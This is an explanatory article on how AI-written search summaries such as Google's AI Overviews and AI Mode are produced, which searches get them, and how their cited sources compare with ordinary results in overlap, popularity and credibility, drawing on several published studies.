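# AI Summaries of Search Results: What They Change for Users and How Reliable They Are

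## How an AI summary of search results is made

An AI summary is an answer that a language model writes from web search results and a search engine shows to its users. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Google's AI Overviews appear on the ordinary results page, usually above the links, while its AI Mode is a separate conversational page where the written answer replaces the list of links. Perplexity, Microsoft's Bing and ChatGPT with its search function also search the web and write their own answers. Researchers call these systems generative search engines.

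*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) reproduces what several engines return for the search "why is python so popular in machine learning". Without a summary, the searcher gets about ten links, each with a title, an address and a line or two of text from the page, and has to open some of them to collect the reasons. With a summary, a block headed "AI Overview" appears above those links and gives the reasons in running text, with links to the pages it cites. For the same question, OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search available returned only a written answer and its supporting links.

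### The index and the ranked list

Google searches the same stock of pages whether or not it shows an AI summary. Its crawler, a program called Googlebot, follows links across the web and copies what it finds. Google stores the copies in an index, which, roughly like the index of a book, records which pages deal with which words and topics. A search runs over these copies, not the live web, so it won't find a page that Googlebot has never reached or that the owner has told Google to leave out. The copies also go out of date. Google warns in *AI features and your website*, an older help page for site owners, that a fresh crawl can take from several days to several months.

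For each query, ranking software scores the indexed pages, mainly on relevance and the authority of the source. Recency, variety and Google's data about the searcher can also change the order. The ten or so highest-scoring pages fill the first results page. These unpaid entries are called organic results, and advertisements often appear among or above them. Under each organic title, Google shows a snippet, a short extract quoted from the page. People rarely look beyond the first ten results, and often not beyond the third. Ranking therefore determines much of what they read, but they still have to compare the sources themselves.

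### From one query to a written answer

In a guide for site owners, which the trade site PPC Land dates to 15 May 2026, Google explains the summary using the example search "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

The search engine first determines whether to write a summary. On the ordinary results page, Google shows one only when its systems rate it as "additive" to the usual results, and often none appears. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports summaries for 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026. This step is mostly absent in AI Mode and Perplexity, where the user has already chosen a written answer.

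Next, a language model turns the one query into several, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn, Google's guide suggests that the model might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and, at the same time, for chemical-free ways to remove weeds and ways to prevent them. Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said on the company's podcast that the system splits a complex query, retrieves results for each part and combines them into one answer, as Search Engine Journal reported. This helps with questions that have several conditions. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, gives the example of a buyer who wants a light laptop that has a long battery life and can edit video, and who can now ask for all of this at once. But the lawn owner asked only how to fix a lawn. The model added prevention and a choice between chemical and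 other methods, and these guesses shape the answer before the engine fetches any pages.

Each search then retrieves its own pages. Google states that its core ranking systems do this retrieval, and that a page qualifies only if it is in the index and Google is allowed to show a snippet from it. Unlike the older help page, the newer guide also requires the site to be included in the AI features in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Fetching documents first and having a model write from them is called retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. It is done because a model's training ends on some date and stores facts imperfectly. The retrieved pages give the model newer material and give the reader sources to check.

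Several searches return far more text than an answer needs, so the engine has to pick passages. Google has not published its method. In a common design, software cuts pages into passages, and a neural network converts the query and each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system then keeps the passages closest to the query, often measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, cos(q, p) = q·p / (|q||p|), which is 1 when they point the same way. A second model may reorder the best candidates. Google tells site owners that they need not cut their pages into small pieces, because its systems can find the relevant part of a long page. The system can select a passage but leave out the sentence before it, such as one limiting the advice to a certain kind of grass.

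The engine then places the question and the chosen passages in the model's input, together with instructions, and the model writes new text. One sentence may combine information from three pages without matching any of them word for word, which is the main difference from a snippet. Because the model picks among probable next words, running the same query again can produce a different summary.

The links can be added in more than one way. A model can cite numbered passages from its input as it writes, or another program can look for pages that support a sentence already written. Google's older help page suggests that some of its links are added the second way, because it said that the company's models "identify more supporting web pages" while the response is being generated. If so, the page linked beside a sentence may not be the page the sentence came from. Google has not explained this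 explicitly, and its statement could also describe other methods.

In the last step, Google displays the summary, cutting long ones short by default. Xu and colleagues had to program their crawler to press "Show more" to get the full text. A desktop screen usually shows about three sources, with the others behind a "Show all" button. The median AI Overview in Kirsten and colleagues' September 2025 tests had nine links, so a reader who presses neither button typically sees the opening of the answer and about a third of its sources.

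### Training memory and fetched pages

This design does not force the model to keep to the passages. Training leaves a great deal of information in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model can answer from those alone. People in the field call this answering from memory, or from internal knowledge. How much an engine does this depends on how its makers set it up.

Kirsten and colleagues measured this with 4,706 English queries in September 2025. The queries came from old Bing searches, questions people had asked ChatGPT, political and scientific topics, product reviews and the day's trending Google searches. The researchers also tested 249 questions of the form "What is the capital of France?", which a large model should be able to answer without looking anything up.

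| Engine | When it searches | Mean pages per query, main test | Mean pages per query, capitals test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search as an option | the model chooses | under 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Search | always, by design | 4 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search | the model chooses | 9 | 4.5 |
| Google AI Overviews | not visible from outside | 9 | 5.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar | always, by design | 14 | 8.7 |

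Searching did not improve accuracy on the questions about capitals. GPT-4o with optional search answered them all correctly without searching. The only mistake in the test came from AI Overviews, which gave Atlanta, the capital of the US state of Georgia, as the capital of the country of Georgia. The pages it retrieved may well have caused the error, since a great many web pages are about the US state.

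The results were reversed for recent events. Kirsten and colleagues took the 100 top trending searches on 15 September 2025 and counted how many of the distinct concepts around each topic an answer covered. On average, GPT-4o Search covered 72%, Google's organic results 67%, and GPT-4o with optional search 51%. For "ricky hatton cause of death", about a British boxer whose death had just become news, the optional-search version lacked the recent information and reported that Hatton was alive. Both OpenAI systems are versions of GPT-4o, so the gap between them is probably mostly due to how much each one fetched. Snapshots from two other days showed the same pattern.

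The number of pages that Google's AI Overviews link to varies a lot from query to query. About 2% of queries produced summaries with links to more than 30 pages, and these tended to be open questions such as "What jobs will AI agents replace?". About 15% of the summaries linked to two pages or fewer, mostly for short factual searches like the motto of Alabama State University. Outsiders can count only the links Google displays, which may leave out pages the model used or include pages the text did not come from. Readers can't tell from the wording which sentences are based on a page and which on the model's training.

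### From featured snippets to AI Mode

Google was answering questions on the results page before language models wrote the answers. Featured snippets, introduced in 2014, copy a passage from a single page and show it above the other results with a link. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat to Bing that searched the web and wrote answers with citations, using a model from OpenAI. Google responded in May 2023 with an opt-in trial called the Search Generative Experience. In May 2024 it renamed the feature AI Overviews and turned it on for ordinary users in the United States. The feature covered more than 100 countries by the end of October 2024, and more than 200 countries and territories by May 2025.

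AI Mode began in March 2025 as a test for paying subscribers in the United States, opened to all American users that May and expanded globally in October. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July 2026 that it had over 1 billion monthly users and that the company had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. The available figure for AI Overviews, cited by Xu and colleagues, is Google's July 2025 count of more than 2 billion users. The two figures, both Google's own, measure different kinds of use, because AI Overviews come with an ordinary search whether or not anyone asks for them, and many of the people counted may not realise that a machine wrote what they read. Pichai said in October 2026 that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, as Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.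 This length matters because fan-out has the most to split when a query is long and has several parts.

The models behind these summaries have changed quickly. In May 2025 AI Overviews and AI Mode both ran on a custom version of Google's Gemini 2.5. On 12 November 2026 Stein (2026), who runs the product side of Google Search, announced a new model for Search worldwide in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. Stein said that it improves fan-out and leads people to a broader range of links, according to Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026). Hydrogen is now the default in AI Mode for everyone, but Google uses it in AI Overviews only for the hardest questions, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. Since 3 December paying subscribers can also use Gemini 4 Neon in AI Mode, Schwartz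 (2026) noted in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*. Two people who type the same question on the same day may therefore read answers from different models. Because of these changes, almost every independent measurement, including those from spring 2026, describes an earlier model than the one now in use.

### What Google has documented and what outsiders infer

Google has confirmed that it retrieves pages from its search index, uses fan-out, and writes the summary from the retrieved pages, and that AI Overviews and AI Mode use different models and techniques. It has also said that it withholds summaries when it lacks confidence in their quality and on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics". Xu and colleagues point out that Google publishes no criteria or thresholds for any of this. Its guides for site owners also don't give the number of extra searches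 per query or the share of an answer that comes from training.

Outsiders fill these gaps by running many searches and comparing the results, but their inferences do not always follow from the data. One example is how the summary's sources relate to Google's normal ranking. Google describes its AI features as "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems". Search Engine Journal concluded from Todorovic's explanation that they run "an entirely separate retrieval layer" on top of that ranking. Xu and colleagues found that almost 30% of the sites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, and interpreted this as a sign of a separate selection mechanism.

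Fan-out alone could produce that gap. A page that ranks first for "best herbicides for lawns" may rank fiftieth for the lawn owner's original question, so using the ordinary ranking system for the extra queries would also bring in sites from beyond the first page of results for that question. Telling the two explanations apart would require the list of extra queries behind each summary, which Google does not publish.

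Similar caution applies to Google's claim, which Xu and colleagues quote, that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the sources or in fact, and Google argues that a model writing from retrieved pages has less need to make things up. That is a sound reason to expect fewer hallucinations, but a true statement on a web page can still fail to reach the reader in other ways. Following a single piece of advice through the whole process helps to show how.

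Suppose a university's gardening page recommends a certain herbicide, but only for one type of grass and only in autumn. The advice won't reach the summary if the extra searches all concern chemical-free methods, or if a page written to attract the search engine ranks higher. The system may select a passage that names the product but omits the season. If another page recommends spring, the model must report the disagreement, choose one season, or blend the two into advice that neither page gives. If the passages don't give a dose, the model may supply one from its training. The link beside the advice may lead to a shop that sells the product but doesn't mention grass types. Even if the summary includes the warning about autumn, it may appear only after the reader presses "Show more".

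## Which searches get a summary

The activation rate is the share of searches that get an AI summary. Published rates for AI Overviews in the United States range from 13.7% to 67%, even though all the data come from between March 2025 and April 2026.

Two teams counted summaries in people's own searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, logged the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center, then reloaded the results pages on 10 and 11 April 2025 to see which had a summary. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had participants install a Chrome extension that checked each page at the moment of the search. Because they were studying clicks, the extension hid the summary from about half of the participants, but it still recorded when Google had sent one.

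Three other teams ran the searches themselves. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 11,372 English queries on Google in 2024 and again in 2025. Most of the queries came from published collections of real questions. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, assembled 11,500 queries in nine sets. They consider one set, 5,000 real searches from a collection called ORCAS, the closest to ordinary use. Xu and colleagues used the searches trending on Google each day.

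| Count | When | What went into it | Searches with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | 900 US adults' own searches (68,879 distinct queries) | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | August to September 2025 | 11,372 fixed queries, US results | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 7–8 December 2025 | 5,000 real queries from ORCAS | 51.5% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January to February 2026 | 70,132 desktop searches by 770 US adults | 42% |
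| Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | 55,393 trending queries | 13.7% |

### How much the mix of queries explains

Two thirds of the queries that Aral and colleagues used were questions, compared with 7.6% of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues used. This matters because Xu and colleagues found summaries for 64.7% of questions and only 9.5% of other searches. At those rates, if two thirds of the trending searches had been questions, about 46% of all the searches would have had summaries instead of 13.7%. That would close roughly 60% of the gap between 13.7% and 67%. The calculation is rough because Aral and colleagues had a language model label each query as a question or not, while Xu and colleagues looked only at its first word.

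Weighting alone can have a similar effect within a single data set. Researchers at Northwestern University's Medill Spiegel Research Center ran 160 queries, split evenly across four kinds of search intent and four industries, and got a summary for 43% of them. When they weighted the same results by how common each intent is in real searches, the rate rose to 69%.

The type of device seems to matter little. Grossman and colleagues simulated a phone in Newark, New Jersey, and found summaries for 65.6% of all 11,500 queries. When they repeated samples of those queries as desktop searches, the figure was 67.2%.

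The query mix is a weaker explanation for the gap between 18% and 42%, since both figures come from Americans' own searches. Google was expanding the feature in the ten months between the two measurements. For identical queries in the United States, Aral and colleagues found summaries on 42% in autumn 2024 and 67% in late summer 2025. The participants differed too. Pew's panel came from a sample of home addresses and was meant to represent the country, whereas Agarwal and Sen recruited paid survey-takers who used Chrome on a desktop and had visited at least 25 websites in the previous 20 days. Neither team tested whether heavier users see more summaries.

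Rates have also fallen at times. Semrush, which sells search-tracking software, found summaries for 6.49% of the keywords it tracks in January 2025, nearly 25% in July and 15.69% in November. Counts taken a few months apart can therefore differ because Google changed a setting, and the later count may be lower.

All five counts in the table predate the redesign of Search that Google announced in May 2026. According to Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026), some queries now take the user straight into an interactive AI interface. A count of AI Overviews may miss those searches, even though the user gets a machine-written answer.

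### What raises and lowers the chance

Among the trending questions, 84.3% of those beginning with "how" and 73.4% of those beginning with "why" got a summary. The rate was lower for "who" (47.9%) and "did" (39.8%) questions, which often ask for a single fact. Longer searches got summaries more often, even among searches that weren't questions, where Xu and colleagues found them for 3.4% of two-word searches and 38.7% of those with six words or more. Chapekis and colleagues saw the same tendencies in their panel, and also found that summaries were more common when a query contained both a noun and a verb.

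Phrasing a search as a question probably raises the chance of a summary by less than these figures suggest. Grossman and colleagues took 1,000 real questions, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", and had a language model turn each one into keywords, like "first cell phone call". Google showed a summary for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions. Question phrasing therefore raised the rate by about ten percentage points when the subject stayed the same, compared with a 55-point gap in the trending data. Most of that larger gap must come from what people are looking for when they type a question.

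Search researchers usually classify searches by intent as informational (to learn something), navigational (to reach a particular site) or transactional (to buy or do something). In the ORCAS set, informational searches were the most likely to get a summary. This fits Google's stated purpose for the feature in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), which is to help people who want to quickly understand information from a range of sources.

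In the seven countries that Aral and colleagues followed from 2024 to 2025, 15% of navigational searches got a summary, compared with 74% of questions. The navigational share may be rising, since they counted a search for just a brand name as navigational. In October 2026, Southern reported in *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* that recent tracking had found summaries on most of the brand-name searches it covered.

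Shopping searches have low summary rates in all three data sets that report them separately: 13% worldwide for Aral and colleagues, 14.6% among the trending queries, and 17.4% for the Amazon product searches that Grossman and colleagues used. Such close agreement is unusual for such different query sets. The rate Aral and colleagues found was up from only 5% in 2024.

Google is cautious about rapidly evolving topics, so it shows summaries less often for recent news. Grossman and colleagues found summaries for 8.1% of trending searches in December 2025, with a rate of 4.8% for topics that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% for older ones. Pew's 18% may be slightly too high because its researchers reloaded pages up to six weeks after the original search, when some topics were no longer new. NewzDash, a company that tracks news in search, put the rate for breaking news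 and major headlines at 5.38%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026).

Big public events can be an exception. On 2 April 2026, when the Artemis II Moon mission launched, Xu and colleagues found summaries for 32.1% of trending searches, more than twice their average. The launch was scheduled in advance, so many web pages about it probably already existed. Google says it tries to withhold summaries when a search is so uncommon or nonsensical that few good pages exist.

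### Sensitive subjects

Google has not published a list of the sensitive topics on which it withholds summaries, so outsiders have to infer one from the results.

Health searches usually get a summary. Hu, Baumann and colleagues, in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, tested 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy, and 84% produced one. In Germany, the rate was above 82% across 50,807 health searches, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*. Google has since removed some health summaries after press reports. The rate for trending health searches was only 26.6%, but that figure is based on just 278 searches.

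Within health, however, Google appeared to avoid summaries on Covid-19, mental health, eating disorders, substance abuse, abortion and specific medications, as Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Avoid Political Content, New Data Shows* reported. The finding comes from *AI Overviews Research*, for which SE Ranking, another seller of search-tracking software, tested 1,200 keywords on health, money, law and politics. Legal keywords got a summary 77.67% of the time and political ones 16.67%. The study probably dates from the second half of 2024, because it compares Google with SearchGPT, a prototype OpenAI was testing then.

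#### The change on Covid

Aral and colleagues found summaries for 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and they attribute the change to American politics. In their account, Google withheld summaries from Covid queries while the Biden administration was pressing platforms to curb misinformation, a policy that the Supreme Court largely upheld in *Murthy v. Missouri*. On the first day of his second term, President Trump signed an order condemning that policy, and the summaries then appeared "almost overnight".

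Google very likely decided to show more summaries for Covid searches, or for a group of topics that included Covid. General growth can't explain the jump, because the rate for health queries in the same countries rose by 42% over the same period, while the rate for Covid queries went from almost zero to roughly that of other health subjects. The sample included only 74 Covid queries, but the change is too large to be due to chance.

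The evidence for the political motive is much weaker. Aral and colleagues have one snapshot from October and November 2024 and the next from late August 2025, so the change could have come at any point in between. Their account of the court case is also wrong. The Supreme Court decided in June 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing, and it did not rule on whether the government's pressure was lawful. They also cite no statement from Google that connects its decision to the order.

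Google may have loosened its limits on medical subjects in general, which would explain the figures just as well. Covid was one of several topics that Google avoided in SE Ranking's test, and others, such as eating disorders and substance abuse, had no part in the dispute over Covid misinformation. In March 2025 Google announced in *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* that newer Gemini models had improved its AI Overviews on health. The post also mentions an expansion to "thousands more health topics", but this is weak evidence for a broader loosening. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Health Overviews & Adds What People Suggest In Search*, the phrase refers to knowledge panels, the fact boxes that Google showed before AI summaries existed, and the wording of the post supports this.

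Only half of the Covid summaries showed any references, compared with 92% of the others, which fits poorly with the idea that Google was waiting until it could answer Covid questions well. Monthly results from early 2025 would help settle the matter. If they showed that Covid summaries appeared within weeks of the order while summaries on abortion and eating disorders stayed blocked, Aral and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

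#### Politicians and political news

Grossman and colleagues asked Google "What is the politician [NAME] known for?" about every member of the US Congress and the runners-up in the last elections. They got a summary 93.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues got one for 7.5% of 2,166 trending searches about politics.

Both results can be right, because the searches share little besides their subject. A question about what a politician is known for is a full sentence, and its answer changes slowly and appears on many pages. Trending searches are mostly short and prompted by something that has just happened, and three quarters of those in the study had three words or fewer. Across all subjects, trending searches that were not questions got a summary 9.5% of the time, so the 7.5% rate for politics is only slightly lower than expected.

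Xu and colleagues see the low figure as consistent with Google's stated caution, but on its own it is weak evidence of a special rule for politics, because the rates for beauty and fashion (3.5%) and climate (7.4%) were lower. A better test would compare political and non-political questions with the same wording and age.

Other studies suggest that Google deliberately withholds some summaries. In SE Ranking's test, no keyword containing "election" or "president" produced one. Australian researchers examined more than 17,000 results pages for political and news searches between April and June 2025 and found summaries on nearly half. On some of the others, Google displayed the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search", most often for political figures and sensitive political topics, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches,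 study finds* (2026). Searchers can't tell from the message whether Google lacked good sources, had a technical problem or chose not to answer. The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch also found that summaries appeared inconsistently across 4,480 election-related searches, as reported in Renascence's *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026).

### Differences between countries

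Aral and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their 2025 results and found that the country a search came from was a better predictor of whether a summary would appear than the query's style or topic. They found summaries in 229 of the 243 countries and territories they tested. In most of these, 55% to 70% of searches got a summary, but only 8.3% did in Somalia and 7.4% in Iceland. More than 99% of Icelanders use the internet, so poor access can't explain the low rate there. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had no summaries, and Aral and colleagues don't explain why.

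They also say the feature spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, which overstates its growth. They searched in only seven countries in 2024, and Google had already extended the feature to more than 100 by the end of that October, while they were still collecting data. The increases within the original seven countries are more reliable because the queries were identical in both years. The rate rose by 44% in the United Kingdom, 60% in the United States and 82% in Brazil.

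All the queries were in English, however, and Google introduces summaries by language as well as by country. When it added several European countries in March 2025, Germany got summaries in German and English, but Belgium got them only in English (Budaraju, 2025, *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe*). An English test at that point would have found summaries in Belgium that people searching in Dutch or French did not get. Likewise, the rates for Japan and Brazil cover only English searches, which are a small share of searches in those countries.

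## Which web pages the model reads and cites

Google lists the web pages it cites beside each summary, and this list is the only public evidence of what the model read. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) searched the data that several engines send with their answers for a longer list of pages the engine had considered. The 1,710 AI Overviews in its July 2026 sample came with 10,125 references and no second list. ChatGPT sent a second list of 1,481 search results, but it included only 5 of the 604 pages that ChatGPT's answers cited, so it can't be the pool from which ChatGPT chose its sources.

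Researchers therefore compare the pages that a summary cites with the pages in the ordinary results.

### Two measures of overlap

Jaccard similarity divides the number of links that two lists share by the number of distinct links in both lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a summary cites nine pages, the first results page lists nine, and three pages appear in both. Together the lists contain 9 + 9 − 3 = 15 distinct pages, so J = 3/15 = 0.20, even though a third of each list matches. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

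Jaccard similarity ignores order. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, gives more weight to agreement near the top, where people look first. For each depth d, take the first d links of both lists and let A_d be the share that they have in common. Then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. Grossman and colleagues used 0.9, so each place counts 10% less than the one above it. The formula is defined for endless lists, so a common approach for shorter ones is to assume that the overlap at the last place continues. On that assumption, if the three shared pages in the example appear in the same order in both lists, the RBO is 0.58 when they take the first three places and 0.16 when they take the last three. The Jaccard similarity is 0.20 either way.

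### How far the cited pages differ from the ordinary results

Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025, of which 7,439 produced sources in the ordinary results, in the AI Overview and in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model with search switched on. For these, the average Jaccard similarity between AI Overviews and the ordinary first page was 0.18 and the average RBO was 0.23. AI Overviews cited 9.24 pages on average and the first page listed 8.75, so a Jaccard score of 0.18 means the two lists typically shared two or three pages. The overlap was highest for debate questions (0.24) and lowest for Amazon product searches (0.08).

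For comparison, the RBO between Google's and Bing's organic results was 0.14 on a sample of 100 queries, so an AI Overview resembles Google's organic results a little more than Bing's results do. AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.11, although Google makes both. On simulated desktop searches, the RBO between the summary and the first page of results rose to 0.31.

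Kirsten and colleagues collected the top 100 organic results for each query and checked whether they included the domains (whole sites, such as nytimes.com) and exact pages that AI Overviews cited. On average, 53% of the cited domains were outside the organic top 10, and 27% were outside the top 100. For exact pages, more than 40% of the links were outside the top 100.

Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of cited domains were missing from the first page, lower than the 53% Kirsten and colleagues found, because the two studies counted different first pages. Xu and colleagues collected about 32 links per page, presumably because they included blocks of videos and social media posts as well as the usual ten results. When they compared only the first ten links, 52% of the cited domains were missing. Kirsten and colleagues had found almost the same share half a year earlier with a very different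 set of queries, so the claim that about half of the cited sites are outside the top ten is one of the better-supported findings about AI Overviews.

In a more recent test, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and reported that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five organic results. This figure is not directly comparable with the lower ones from other studies because it is a share of the organic results rather than of the citations. The sample contained 14,443 top-five links and 23,657 citations, with 6,412 pages in both groups. The overlap is therefore 44% of the top-five links but 27% of the citations, and the Jaccard similarity of the two pools is 6,412/31,688, or 0.20.

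| Study | Queries | What counts as a match | Share of the summary's sources that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | mixed, September 2025 | same site, top 10 | 47% |
| Xu and colleagues | trending, March to April 2026 | same site, top 10 | 48% |
| Xu and colleagues | trending, March to April 2026 | same site, top 5 | 31.5% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | health, September 2026 | same page, top 5 | 27% |

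Agnoli and colleagues collected 3,481 AI Overviews, and 327 of them cited no sources. The share was 6.4% for questions they classed as low risk and 17.6% for high-risk ones, such as possible emergencies. Questions whose summaries cited no sources averaged 74 words, compared with 41 for the others, so length may explain part of the difference.

Fan-out can add good pages, so low overlap isn't necessarily a fault. A search engine could also avoid the difference by summarizing its ordinary search results. Grossman and colleagues note that the Russian engine Yandex appears to do this with its top five. Answers drawn from different sources can still be similar. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, put 500 questions to Google in English and in Chinese translation. The two sets of answers had only 179 of 5,341 websites in common, a Jaccard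 similarity of 0.034. Yet the median cosine similarity in meaning between matching answers was at least 0.70 out of a possible 1 for every pair of systems tested. That measure captures an answer's topic and general content, but may not detect a wrong number or a missing warning.

### Popular sites or obscure ones

Grossman and colleagues and Kirsten and colleagues both found that AI Overviews cite somewhat less popular sites than the ordinary results do. Both used Tranco, a website popularity ranking that researchers built for such studies. In the December 2025 data, 37.8% of links in the ordinary results and 36.5% of AI Overview citations went to the 1,000 most popular sites. In the September 2025 data, the figures were 38% and 34%, and for the top million sites they were 89% and 85%.

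These differences are small, but the gap is much larger for the source in first place, which came from a top-1,000 site for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search and 40.0% in AI Overviews. Sites ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 lost the most, after allowing for other differences. These sites get a lot of traffic, but many people wouldn't recognise their names. Other engines cite popular sites even less. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 27.9% of its sources from the top 1,000, and the sites that Perplexity's Sonar model cited had a median rank of 5,647, compared with 2,352 for Google's organic results.

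Aral and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI Overviews cited the top 1,000 sites significantly more often than ordinary search did, and every less popular group of sites significantly less often. They warn that this could concentrate information production among a few large publishers.

The disagreement isn't due to timing, because all three studies collected data between August and December 2025. It probably isn't due to the queries either, since two of the collections that Aral and colleagues used also supplied queries to the other studies. The studies differ in three other ways that could explain it.

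The most important difference between the studies may be location. The other two studies report mainly on searches from the United States. Aral and colleagues ran each English query from up to 243 countries and territories, and averaged the results over every combination of country and query. For a search from Kenya, Google's ordinary results may include Kenyan sites that rank low in a worldwide list, while the summary may cite the same international pages an American would see. The average over all countries would then show summaries favouring the most popular sites, even if that were untrue in the United States. Aral and colleagues could check this without new data by reporting the American searches separately.

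The popularity lists also differ. Aral and colleagues used Cisco's Umbrella list, which ranks domains by how often devices on Cisco's network look up their addresses. Apps and background services make many of these lookups, so the list reflects more than visits by people. Tranco combines several lists.

The last difference is the unit of counting, and the paper's supplement weakens its claim about obscure sites. When Aral and colleagues matched domains to the Cisco list, 23.3% of those cited in AI Overviews were outside the top million, compared with 21.2% of those in the ordinary results, which suggests that AI Overviews cite slightly more obscure sites. Their main result instead averages the shares calculated for each search, so a summary with two links counts as much as one with twenty. The two calculations could give different results if the summaries with the longest source lists cite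 the most obscure sites.

For searches in the United States, the evidence suggests a small shift away from popular sites across the whole list and a clear shift away from them in the first position. For searches elsewhere, the only large study is by Aral and colleagues, and its result depends on the counting method.

### How credible the cited sites are

Xu and colleagues scored sites with PC1, which combines several sets of ratings by experts and ordinary people into one number between 0 and 1. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that AI Overviews cited had a mean score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the links on the same results pages. The cited sites had a higher mean in all 19 subject categories, although the difference was too uncertain to be conclusive in three small ones.

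Much of this gap comes from social media. Platforms where anyone can post, such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Reddit, made up 49.9% of the first-page links but only 14.2% of the summary's citations. But people seldom read the whole results page, so Xu and colleagues also compared the summary with only the first few links.

| Ordinary links included | Mean score of the summary's sources | Mean score of the ordinary links |
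|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The summary's score changes slightly from row to row because each row covers only the queries where both the summary and the results it is compared with have rated links. Someone who used to read the first three results and now reads the summary is relying on sources that are about as credible as before, or very slightly less so. The summary's sources are clearly more credible only when compared with results lower on the page.

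Other rating databases support this reading. With Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates the accuracy and political leaning of media outlets, AI Overviews still scored well above the full page (by 0.106). With two other databases, the gap was 0.013 in favour of AI Overviews and 0.007 against them, and the latter could be due to chance. More generous grading doesn't explain these smaller gaps, because PC1 also shows a gap of less than 0.01 on the sites that the two databases cover. The mean PC1 score of the ordinary links also rises from about 0.61 to about 0.8 on those sites, so the databases must leave out low-scoring sites, very probably the social platforms. Among the sites that remain, summaries and ordinary results score nearly the same.

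Cited sites from beyond the first page had a higher mean score (0.757) than those that also appeared on it (0.724). Only 3.4% of the links to sites from beyond the first page led to social platforms.

#### Studies that found less credible sources

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sites and significantly fewer high-credibility ones. They also used Media Bias/Fact Check, so the database alone doesn't explain why their result differs, but the way they used it may.

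The database rates only media outlets, so just 18.7% of the AI Overview references and 20.8% of the ordinary results had a rating, and the comparison leaves out about four fifths of the links. Aral and colleagues also merged the "medium" and "low" ratings into a single low-credibility category. A medium rating means that a site is sometimes inaccurate or not very open about itself, while a low rating can mean that it spreads conspiracy theories. And with 2.8 million results, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

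The politician searches in the study by Grossman and colleagues show how much it can matter to merge medium and low ratings. In those searches, 11.4% of the rated AI Overview sources had a medium or low rating, compared with 10.6% of the ordinary results. Nearly all of these were medium, and only 0.5% of the AI Overview sources and 0.2% of the ordinary results were rated low. Ratings were available for only about half of the sources. A gap of less than one percentage point is weak evidence that AI Overviews rely on less credible sources about politicians, though Gemini's figure of 15.0% is more worrying.

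The critics' best evidence is about health. Agnoli and colleagues assessed individual pages rather than the reputation of each site. A program checked each page for features such as a named author with credentials, references, dates and a disclosure of funding. These criteria come from two long-established checklists for medical websites. AI Overview sources scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of the six criteria. The program agreed with human coders on 84% of judgments, which is decent for this kind of work, though that comparison covered only three questions. A missing date or disclosure doesn't mean the medical content is wrong.

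#### What can be reconciled

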